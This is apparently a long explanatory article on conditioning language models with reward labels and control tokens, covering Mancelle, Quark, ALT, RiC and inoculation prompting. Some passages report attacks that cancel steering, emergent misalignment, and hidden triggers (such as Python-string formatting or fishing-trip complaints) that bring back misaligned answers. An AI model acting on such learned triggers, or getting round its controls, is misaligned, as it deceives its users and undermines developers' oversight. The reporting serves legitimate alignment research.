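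The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Castillo and colleagues began with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 and kept 16,261 that were consistent and neither too rare nor too common. They merged near-duplicates and chose the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 semantic features for the larger model, Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. For each segment of roughly 256 tokens, the encoder gets a list of up to 48 features that are present and up to 48 that are absent.

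A model will ignore a control that tells it nothing new. With C for the text so far, Y for the next segment and F for the control, Castillo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible training loss on a segment falls by

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

if the model reads the control. H is the average uncertainty about Y, and I is the information about Y that F adds to C. If the earlier text already gives away the label, the difference is zero and training provides no reason to use it. The same would be true of a toxicity label in a thread where every comment is abusive.

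To make the control more informative, the researchers cut the training documents at 15% of segment boundaries and attached continuations from elsewhere. At the smaller model size, this splicing increased steerability at full strength by 12.2%.

When nobody sets the control, the model predicts the features of the next segment and uses them as its own labels.

#### How well Mancelle steers

In the main test, the model had to answer ordinary questions while bringing in an unrelated concept. The test used 100 concepts with ten questions each, and another language model gave every answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Castillo and colleagues then used the first 50 concepts in an automated search for additions to the prompt that would cancel the steering.

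| Model and method | Concept score | Share kept after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.31 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.21 | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such instructions | 1.61 | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of features | 1.13 | 73% |

Pythia is the closest match to Mancelle in size and training data, and both of its fine-tuned versions learned from the same steered conversations as Mancelle. One steered more strongly than Mancelle, so strong steering doesn't require labels in pretraining, though that version had the advantage of receiving its instructions in the same form in training and testing.

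Mancelle's advantage was in resisting text that worked against the steering, and this advantage grew as the attacks got stronger. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning cancelled 2 of 37 steered concepts on Mancelle, but 21 of 47 and 11 of 33 on the two fine-tuned Pythias. When the attacker could adjust the model's numerical inputs directly, Mancelle kept 81% of its concept score and the Pythias kept 33% to 42%. Attacks that write into the model's inner layers weakened Mancelle about as much as they weakened other models.

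The cleanest comparison is at the smaller size, between Mancelle-400M (412 million parameters, using an earlier set of 2,074 features) and an ordinary model of 399 million parameters trained on the same data with the same recipe.

| Model and method | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M, control channel | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary model, separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.93 | 0.98 |
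| Ordinary model, instruction in the prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary model, concept added to its internal activity | 1.43 | 0.05 |

After each of four kinds of attack, Mancelle-400M still had a concept score of 1.25 to 1.50, while the ordinary model had at most 0.83. But the ordinary model kept about the same share of its starting score, because that score was low. At this size, the evidence for stronger steering is better than the evidence for greater resistance to attack.

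Neither comparison includes a model trained with the same labels as ordinary tokens during pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did, so it is unclear how much of Mancelle's robustness comes from the separate channel and how much from introducing the labels early.

#### What the control costs

Strong steering damaged the answers. Mancelle-3B's fluency was 0.97 out of 2 at the setting in the table, and its overall quality was well below that of the two models that followed prompts. When steered at full strength toward the concept of loans and mortgages, it answered a question about why Kobe beef is expensive by describing the beef as a financial asset with a liquidity premium.

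Mancelle-3B also did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most general benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.0% against 38.6%). Castillo and colleagues attribute this to having repeated the same data nearly ten times. They repeated it partly because labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had expected their much simpler labels to require little computation.

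Mancelle's features describe what a text is about rather than how good it is. A user could in principle set several features at once, but the researchers tested only one concept at a time and did not measure trade-offs between rewards. Steering the model away from a concept was also harder than steering it towards one. Reversing the concept's control signal worked well, but when the researchers described in words what to avoid, the model moved towards the concept instead.

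### Who may set the control?

Anyone who can choose the control token for a model trained with good and bad labels can ask for bad text as well as good. A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert the good token, remove control tokens from user input and block the bad token in the output, but it can't enforce these measures once the weights are public.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that control tokens in general train the model to produce harmful text and then rely on a switch to suppress it, which attackers can find or manipulate in an open model. Their alternative keeps harmful passages in the training text but trains the model to predict only the harmless text that follows, which requires it to make some sense of the harmful part.

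Wang and colleagues continued training OLMo, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on about 4 billion tokens, 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. With their method, the model recognised toxic comments better than one trained normally on the same text, and it produced much less toxicity. They did not compare it with a control-token model, so the experiment supports their alternative but does not measure how exposed control tokens are.

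Their approach also removes the option to adjust the model's safety level. A moderator who wants realistic examples of abuse to test a filter can't get them from a model that never learned to write any. Reward conditioning can offer a choice of safety levels only if the model has learned the low levels too, and then somebody has to decide who may request them.

Mancelle's separate channel partly addresses this concern, because text in a prompt can't write to it. But when nobody sets the control, the model predicts features from the text so far, so a clever prompt might influence them indirectly. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect an attacker to need access to the model's internals. Their robustness tests don't resolve whether a prompt alone could do this, because they used full steering strength, where the requested features completely replace the predicted ones.

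### Does bad behaviour leak into unlabelled use?

In theory, an ideal model trained with good and bad tokens, when given neither, produces good and bad text in the same proportions as its training data, just as an ordinary model does. The good token makes the model safer, so it must always be included. *Safety Pretraining* tags only unsafe text and leaves mostly safe text untagged, so its model should produce mostly safe text by default. This design depends on behaviour learned from tagged text not appearing when the tag is absent.

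The best evidence on whether bad behaviour stays tied to the bad label comes from inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning technique that uses a plain-language instruction much like a bad label. When training data teach something harmful along with something useful, trainers add an instruction that asks for the harmful behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model can then fit the harmful data by following the instruction, so training is less likely to make it harmful in general. The trainers remove the instruction before the model is used.

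Inoculation prompting works well on standard tests. It is mainly used against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in many unrelated ways. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment when the technique was used to train production models. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), one of the two papers that introduced the technique, found that instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly also suppressed it better afterwards.

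But the model still learns the behaviour. The other founding paper, Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the prompt "You are evil" brought it back in models trained on insecure code. Prompts that only mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", also brought it back to some degree.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same with several other datasets. Harmless prompts could bring back the behaviour if their form was similar to the training instruction's, and so could prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

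Dubiński and colleagues also showed that models can learn labels that nobody intended. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. On ordinary questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Accidental labels like these can interfere with a deliberate bad label. If most of the toxic text in the training data comes from one kind of forum, the style of that forum may trigger toxic output regardless of which label is used.

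O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Korbak, came closest to testing an actual "bad" token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They invented a token for a "quarantine" context. Because a new token has no meaning at first, they gave it one before fine-tuning by training the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in quarantine and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model, which had 120 billion parameters, to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, always with the quarantine token in its instructions.

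Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a comparison model not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over, as intended. But prompts that resembled the training context brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token, and the benefit was not reliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall.

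O'Brien and colleagues point out that a token has one practical advantage over a phrase, because developers can stop the model from ever generating it, and so from putting itself in quarantine. But blocking the token can't stop the leak through similar prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also produce internal activity closer to that of the original training context. Developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test before release.

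All of this evidence comes from models that learned the bad behaviour late, after ordinary pretraining. Comparisons of early and late labels suggest that a label used from the start of pretraining might better confine the bad behaviour to prompts that contain it. But those studies tested whether models resist harmful requests and retraining, not whether a harmless prompt can trigger the bad behaviour as the label would.

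Researchers are also trying to repair or avoid the leak. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the old training instruction as a trigger and trains the model further to give its normal answer even when the instruction is present. For reward conditioning, this would mean disabling the low setting. Riché and colleagues put the bad behaviour in a set of extra weights instead of a prompt, then remove those weights after training, so there is no phrase to imitate. Across nine test cases, the simplest version suppressed bad behaviour strongly and left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it kept less of the behaviour the trainers wanted.

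## How does repeated sampling and relabelling improve the model?

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, addressed thin coverage in the training data by having the model write new examples, which they scored, labelled and added to the data. They repeated this many times, so the best label came to stand for better and better text.

### The loop

Quark starts with an ordinary pretrained model, a set of prompts and a scorer.

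1. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the scorer rates it.
2. The researchers add the responses to a pool, sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into K groups of equal size.
3. Each group gets its own control token, from 1 for the worst group to K for the best.
4. The model trains on examples from all K groups, with the group's token in front of each prompt.
5. The model writes new responses with the top token in front of every prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

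After training, the user puts the top token in front of a prompt. For a prompt x and a response y from group k, the training loss is

loss = −log P(y | x, k) + β × Σ KL(P₀ ‖ P)

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The second is a KL penalty, summed over the positions in the response, where P₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token and P is the trained model's distribution given token k. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so the penalty is high when the trained model assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. Quark also computes the divergence exactly at each position instead of estimating it.

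### Why rank the responses?

Raw scores can bunch together or vary widely, and reinforcement learning algorithms need extra mechanisms to handle this. Ranking the samples avoids the problem by discarding the scale of the scores. For a single reward, it also solves the coverage problem, because each reward token has the same number of examples. Ranking also removes the need to guess which target reward is high but still achievable.

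The drawback is that a token has no fixed meaning, because the top token stands for the best 1/K of the current pool, and the pool keeps changing. Suppose K is 5 and 1% of the original model's responses are excellent. Those responses all fall in the top fifth and make up 5% of it, so an ideal model given the top token writes excellent responses 5% of the time. If each round adds as many responses as the pool started with, the pool is then 3% excellent and the top fifth is 15% excellent. In later rounds the rate rises to 35%, 70% and 100%. This calculation ignores the KL penalty. Flaws that the scorer overrates would spread in the same way, like the cheats in Marks's proposal.

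Lu and colleagues observed this kind of shift in their toxicity experiment. Text generated under all five tokens, including the worst, became less toxic as training went on, but at any given point a better token still produced less toxic text than a worse one. The tokens therefore gave graded control over toxicity, though a user who wanted a particular level would have to measure how toxic each token's output currently was.

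### Less toxic text

The main experiment used GPT-2 large and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored the continuations, and K was 5. For comparison, the researchers trained another model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF at the time. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

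| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Both methods removed most of the toxicity, and Quark's text stayed closer to the original model's fluency. Quark also had lower maximum toxicity, and the gap was wider on creative writing prompts, which neither model had trained on (0.193 against 0.234).

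Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, so human ratings are an important check. Raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts of each type. On the toxicity prompts, they judged Quark and PPO less toxic equally often, in 12% of pairs each, although Lu and colleagues write that Quark beat every alternative. Quark won on fluency (28% to 18%) and on staying on topic (22% to 14%). On the creative writing prompts, it also won on toxicity (15% to 8%). The study has no error bars. The safest reading is that Quark matched PPO on toxicity and wrote somewhat better text.

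Lu and colleagues then changed parts of the loop to find out which ones mattered, using a separate set of prompts.

| New samples come from | Training uses | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with the top token | All groups | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| The model with a random token | All groups | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| The original model | All groups | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| The model with the top token | Top group only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
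| The model, without any tokens | Top group only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

When all new samples came from the original model, conditioning still reduced toxicity on the test prompts to 0.291, from 0.527 for the untrained model. Sampling with the top token accounted for the rest of the improvement. Training only on the top group made the text less toxic but far less fluent, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The worse examples therefore helped preserve ordinary language, as labelled bad text did in pretraining. The last row is close to simple filtering, which did worse than the full method on both measures.

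Without the KL penalty, toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity rose only to 13.29. Using more groups lowered toxicity further but made the text slightly less fluent.

Each Quark token has its own entry in the model's vocabulary. As a safeguard for public releases, Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the entries for the worst groups, though they don't expect this to prevent all bad output.

### Sentiment and repetition

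In the next experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts with the opposite sentiment. After negative prompts, Quark produced positive continuations 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 18.9% for CTRL, the earlier model with control codes. After positive prompts, 27.5% of Quark's continuations were still positive, compared with 32.2% for PPO. Raters preferred Quark to PPO for both kinds of prompt.

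The third experiment rewarded a smaller GPT-2 for avoiding repeated phrases, with samples sorted by reward into eight groups. Raters gave Quark 2.77 out of 5 overall, below the 3.00 for unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. A model trained with both methods scored 3.87, close to the 4.07 for the human originals.

That combination is the closest the study comes to multiple objectives, but both parts addressed the same fault. Lu and colleagues left controlling several rewards at once to future work.

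### Conditioning without the loop

Sampling and scoring new text takes time, and may be unnecessary if a dataset already contains good responses. Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They scored about 100,000 existing responses with a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons, rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and wrote each score into the prompt as a number. This is essentially the Decision Transformer applied to single responses. At test time, they requested a score of 5.0, although most of the training data lay between −2.5 and 2.5.

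They compared this with PPO and three simpler kinds of training. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10.

| Method | GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that ignores the scores | 6.45 | not given |
| Training only on responses with above-average scores | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Weighting each response by its score | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward conditioning | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

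Human graders also rated reward conditioning and PPO about equal, and ahead of the other methods, on richness, clarity and tone, but they didn't judge truthfulness. The difference in compute is somewhat inflated because Hu and colleagues hadn't fully optimised their PPO system.

The requested score can change the kind of response as well as its quality. When a user asked how to manage time better, the model produced a helpful answer at a requested score of 5.0, a vague question at 0.0, and a request for Python code about differential equations at −5.0. Low-scoring training examples were apparently often irrelevant rather than mildly unhelpful.

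Hu and colleagues did well without resampling, whereas Quark lost much of its benefit when all samples came from the original model. This is probably because Hu and colleagues trained on text from people and other models, which already included many good answers, while Quark's original model, GPT-2 large, rarely wrote good continuations.

### Words in place of tokens

A new reward token means nothing to the model at first, unlike a word such as "nontoxic". *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) keeps Quark's loop but replaces its five tokens with phrases ranging from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The method, called ALT, also adds a loss term that rewards varied output.

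On the toxicity test, ALT's average maximum toxicity was 0.082. Perspective had changed since 2022, so the researchers rescored Quark's model and got 0.148 rather than 0.196. They don't appear to have rescored PPO, so their claim that ALT reduces toxicity by 62% compared with PPO uses a new score for ALT and an old one for PPO. The comparison with Quark is therefore more trustworthy.

They next trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent". This time they also trained their own Quark model. They ranked the responses to each prompt separately and found this crucial. If all responses are ranked together, those to easy prompts can fill the top group, so the token partly reflects the prompt's difficulty as well as the response's quality.

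| Model | Reward model's score | GPT-4 prefers it to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% |

Quark's summaries received higher rewards than PPO's, but GPT-4 usually preferred PPO's. ALT matched PPO with summaries that were about a third shorter.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues emphasise that ALT needed only about 20% of PPO's training samples, but they count only prompts. In each round, ALT generated nearly 200,000 responses, 96 per prompt, and trained on ten per prompt. It is unclear how the two methods compare in total computation.

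#### Helpful and harmless replies

The last experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and conversations from HH-RLHF. GPT-3.5 sorted each reply into one of four classes: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". The model then learned to write replies when given one of these labels. Over 20 rounds, the number of replies in the best class rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by 50%. The final model was slightly less harmful than one trained with DPO and nearly as good overall.

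Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared this with their own version of SteerLM, a method that conditions on numerical ratings of several attributes. They kept GPT-3.5's judgements but wrote them as numbers, so "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". The numerical version became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, often declining to answer or changing the subject. It also drifted much further from ordinary text. This suggests familiar words are easier to learn from than numbers, at least for a small model. The comparison is weak evidence about SteerLM itself, because SteerLM trains mainly on existing responses with ratings learned from human annotators.

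The four classes form a single scale from worst to best. Every harmful reply gets the same label, however helpful it is, so a user can't ask for a little more help in exchange for a little more risk. The experiment combined two objectives into one reward and didn't test whether the model could trade them off. GPT-3.5 was used both to label the training data and to judge the results. When a user asked how to prank a sister through her shampoo bottle, the ALT model's reply expressed sympathy for the user's difficult situation and invited them to say more.

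More detailed feedback didn't help. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short comment on each summary instead of choosing a label, the model's score on the reward model fell from 2.89 to 2.82. Abadal Lloret and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent feedback, since GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. Another plausible cause is that almost every comment is unique, so few examples share a label.

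### How current training differs

For a single reward, these studies show that conditioning could match PPO in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with simpler software. The software advantage has since shrunk. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and instead samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) explains. This resembles ALT's ranking within each prompt, but GRPO directly raises the probability of better answers and lowers that of worse ones, with no label in the prompt. GRPO is now widely used to train models on problems whose final answers a program can check. *Think Natively* (2025) lists the AI companies DeepSeek and Mistral among GRPO's users.

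GRPO research also shows why ALT's results should be considered alongside its sample counts. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a method that scores each step of a solution by sampling continuations from it. The method beat standard GRPO per training update but finished 14.3 percentage points behind when both could generate the same number of tokens.

Reward conditioning is still used as an addition to GRPO. *RC-GRPO* (2026) applies this combination to agents that call software tools over several turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks these agents completed.

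| Model and preparation | GRPO | GRPO with reward conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.75 | 46.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward-conditioned fine-tuning | 73.75 | 85.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.00 | 35.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-conditioned fine-tuning | 46.25 | 48.75 |

The largest gain for each model came from the preparation. Conditioning during GRPO helped only when the model had already learned what the reward labels meant. The percentages imply a test of just 80 tasks, so Llama's final improvement amounts to two tasks and Qwen's to nine.

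### One token for each reward

Two studies from 2023 took up the problem that Lu and colleagues left open. Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *STEER*, trained GPT-2 large to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, such as Shakespeare's or that of song lyrics. A good rewrite has to match the style, read fluently and keep the meaning. The researchers first multiplied the scores for these three qualities into one reward, represented by a single token, as in ordinary Quark. They then gave each score its own token and put all three in the prompt.

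| Reward in the prompt | Style | Fluency | Meaning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined token | 42.8 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 19.9 |
| Three separate tokens | 47.0 | 83.6 | 71.5 | 27.4 |

Separate tokens improved every score, even though these goals partly conflict. For example, copying the input preserves its meaning perfectly but leaves the style unchanged. Hallinan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more detailed signal, since very different rewrites can earn the same combined score.

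Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, found a smaller benefit in a 0.7-billion-parameter model that explains its answers to questions. They rewarded correct answers, and explanations that were plausible, free of repetition and consistent with the right answer. On five sets of questions, using a separate token for each reward scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on a combined 100-point scale than using a single token for the product of the rewards. Introducing the tokens one at a time worked better on one set and slightly worse on the other four.

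Both studies requested the best level of every reward, so they show that separate tokens help a model do well on every reward at once, but not whether a user could choose different trade-offs.

Ramnath and colleagues also found that adding a second reward can replace one fault with another. When they used a weak measure of factual accuracy as the reward, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeating a true statement, such as that a snow leopard is a cat, is a safe way to stay accurate. After they added a reward for varied wording, the model began to leave its explanations unfinished. For example, when asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia.

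## How are several rewards written into one prompt?

Hallinan, Ramnath and their colleagues always requested the best level of every reward. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) let the user choose the balance. Their method, RiC, puts a numerical score for each objective into the prompt. A formula turns the user's preference vector into the scores to request, so one model serves every preference.

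### Scores as text

RiC starts from existing prompts and responses. A separate reward model for each objective scores every response. The reward models use different scales, so the researchers subtract each reward's average over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose helpfulness scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and harmlessness scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A response with raw scores of 4.0 for helpfulness and −0.7 for harmlessness gets normalized scores of 1.5 and −0.4, which means it is much more helpful than the average response and slightly less harmless.

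The researchers round these scores to one decimal place and add them after the user's question, each behind a marker such as "helpful score". They then fine-tune the model to predict the response. For a question x, a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and rewards r₁ to r_N, the loss is

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, r₁, …, r_N, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

with the sum running over the response's tokens. This is ordinary next-token prediction with a longer prompt. Another objective costs one more reward model and a few more tokens per example.

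Yang and colleagues first conditioned the model on one reward at a time. For both harmlessness and helpfulness, the achieved reward rose with the target reward.

An earlier experiment with simulated robots suggests why separate scores are better than one combined score. In *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a version of the Decision Transformer on a running robot that must balance speed against energy use. The model reached a hypervolume of 5.59 million with a separate target return for each objective, compared with 4.43 million with a single weighted target. The gap almost vanished when the model also received the preference vector (5.73 against 5.70 million), so the separate targets seem to have helped mainly by showing which balance the user wanted.

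Numbers also have a more stable meaning than Quark's ranked tokens, which change meaning as the pool of samples improves. RiC measures scores against the average and spread of the original dataset, so a score of 1.5 should mean the same thing throughout training. But some scores have far fewer examples than others, whereas ranking gives every token the same number. Scores from −4 to 4, written to one decimal place, have 81 possible values, which makes 6,561 combinations for two rewards and more than half a million for three. The main dataset has about 160,000 prompts. Most combinations are rare or absent, and the model has to learn that 1.4 and 1.5 mean nearly the same thing.

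Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, consider this a weakness, because language models often handle fine numerical differences badly. They instead use a library of functions that each value the rewards differently, and label each response with a token for the function that ranks it highest relative to other responses. Twelve volunteers judged humour and helpfulness, and preferred the resulting model to RiC in 46 of 60 votes. But the votes covered only five prompts, so a couple of unlucky answers from RiC could account for much of the difference.

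### New responses near the front

The original data contain few responses close to the Pareto front, so the fine-tuned model generates more of them in online rounds of four steps each.

1. The researchers draw 20,000 prompts from the training set. For each prompt, they request the maximum of every reward except one, and a random value for the remaining one.
2. The model writes a response to each prompt.
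3. The reward models score the responses. The researchers label each response with the scores it achieved, whatever they had requested.
4. They discard weak responses and fine-tune the model on the rest for another 4,000 steps, along with a smaller set of original examples.

SteerLM also trains on its own new responses, but the reward combinations in its prompts come from existing examples. RiC uses combinations closer to the Pareto front than most of the data.

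The filter in step 4 sets a threshold for each reward at the 0.7 quantile, the value that 70% of responses do not exceed. It discards a response only if the response is at or below the threshold on every reward. For normally distributed scores, the threshold is about 0.5. A response that scores 2.0 for harmlessness and −2.5 for helpfulness passes, as does one that scores 0.6 and −1.0. A response that scores 0.4 on both is discarded, although someone who cares equally about the two objectives would prefer it to either of the others.

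The filter is also fairly loose. If the two rewards were independent, it would discard 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of responses. It discards fewer when the rewards conflict, because fewer responses are weak on both. If the rewards were exact opposites, it would discard 40%.

### From preferences to target rewards

A user's preference vector for harmlessness and helpfulness might be (0.8, 0.2), but the prompt has to contain a score for each. The simplest conversion is linear, so a weight of 0.8 becomes the score 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Yang and colleagues instead derive the scores by solving an optimisation problem.

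Let zᵢ be the level that objective i reaches, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. The best levels for a preference vector w

maximise w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N, subject to z₁ᵖ + … + z_Nᵖ ≤ 1

A second condition requires that an objective with a larger weight get at least as high a level as one with a smaller weight. The number p, which must be greater than 1, determines which combinations of levels are assumed to be possible. With two objectives and p = 2, these combinations fill a quarter circle, so a model can reach 1 on one objective only if it gets 0 on the other, but it can reach about 0.71 on both. As p increases, the region expands towards a square, and the objectives conflict less.

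The solution takes a few lines. At the best point, the limit on the levels is fully used up, since otherwise some level could rise. Introducing a multiplier μ for the limit and setting the derivative for each zᵢ to zero gives

wᵢ = μ p zᵢᵖ⁻¹

Each zᵢ is therefore proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the levels so that they exactly meet the limit gives

zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

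Larger weights produce larger levels, so the second condition holds automatically. For p = 2, the formula simplifies to the weight divided by the length of the preference vector:

zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + … + w_N²)

One more assumption turns levels into requests. Yang and colleagues treat the achieved reward as rising in a straight line with the target reward, so that the target is simply

target rewardᵢ = lowestᵢ + zᵢ × (highestᵢ − lowestᵢ)

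Suppose both rewards range from −3 to 3. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) and p = 2, the weight vector has length √0.68, or about 0.825. The levels are 0.97 and 0.24, and the targets are about 2.8 and −1.5.

When p = ∞, the only limit is that no level may exceed 1, so the best choice is 1 for every objective, whatever the user's weights. To make the levels depend on the weights again, Yang and colleagues lower the ceiling, and so the level, to N × wᵢ for each objective whose weight wᵢ is below an equal share, 1/N. The other objectives stay at 1. For a weight of 0.2 with two objectives, the level is 0.4 and the target is −3 + 0.4 × 6 = −0.6. They chose this ceiling rather than deriving it from the optimisation problem, and they use this version in their main experiments because it is simpler.

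The table shows what the three rules request for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Preference vector | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.8, −1.8) | (2.8, −1.5) | (3, −0.6) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1.2, 1.2) | (3, 3) |

With equal weights, the linear rule sets the requested score to 0 on both objectives. After normalisation, 0 is the average of the training data, so someone who wants a response that is both harmless and helpful ends up requesting an average one. The other two rules set both scores above average.

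In the first row, all three rules turn a weight of zero on helpfulness into a request for the lowest possible helpfulness, when it ought to mean that the user doesn't care how helpful the response is. Likewise, a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gets a request for the least harmless response in the range. A prompt that leaves out the zero-weighted score would serve an indifferent user better, but RiC always trains with every score present.

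### Requesting the maximum of everything

Taken literally, the request for (3, 3) assumes that the objectives don't conflict, since a single response would have to reach the top of both ranges. Such responses are very rare. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, about one response in 550,000 would exceed 3 on both, and the negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness makes them rarer still. The requests in the experiments were more extreme. Yang and colleagues set the range by drawing 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and taking the smallest and largest, usually around −4 and 4, so that outliers in the dataset wouldn't determine it.

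The p = ∞ rule therefore depends on extrapolation. The network may have learned that a higher first number goes with more harmless text and a higher second number with more helpful text. If it can combine the two patterns, an impossible request for both maximums could still produce a response that is about as good on both as the model can write. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. The online rounds help indirectly by adding examples with scores closer to both maximums, but the labels are achieved scores, so (4, 4) appears in training only if a response earns it.

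Zhu and colleagues had advised against requesting the maximum of every objective at once, because the model has never seen that combination and competing objectives can't all reach their maximum together. They instead set the targets with a linear regression that predicts, from a preference vector, the returns of expert demonstrations with that preference. A higher target for speed then comes with a lower target for saving energy. This method requires demonstrations with known preferences, which datasets of human conversations usually lack.

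Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, also kept their requests close to achievable returns. During training, their program picks one of the best combinations of returns it has already achieved and raises the target for a single objective by a random amount, at most one standard deviation. They tested it on a toy game in which a submarine trades fuel against treasure and the front of ten best trade-offs bends inwards. The program found all ten, while a method that trained a separate policy for each weighted sum of the objectives found only the two extremes.

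### Assistants and summaries

Yang and colleagues tested RiC with Llama-2 7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, and compared it with two methods based on PPO. The first applies RLHF to the weighted sum of the rewards, with a separate training run for each of five preference vectors. The second, Rewarded Soups (2023), trains one model per reward and then averages the models' parameters, weighted by the user's preference vector.

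The assistant task used HH-RLHF, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The researchers generated answers to 2,000 test prompts for each preference vector and plotted the average rewards. For harmlessness against helpfulness, and for humour against helpfulness, RiC's curve lay outside those of the other two methods. RLHF beat Rewarded Soups, which suggests that averaging parameters reduces quality somewhat.

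The achieved rewards covered a much smaller range than the requested ones. Average harmlessness scores in the plot lie roughly between 0 and 1.2, although the targets ran from about −4 to 4. The numbers in the prompt shifted the scores in the right direction but predicted their values poorly.

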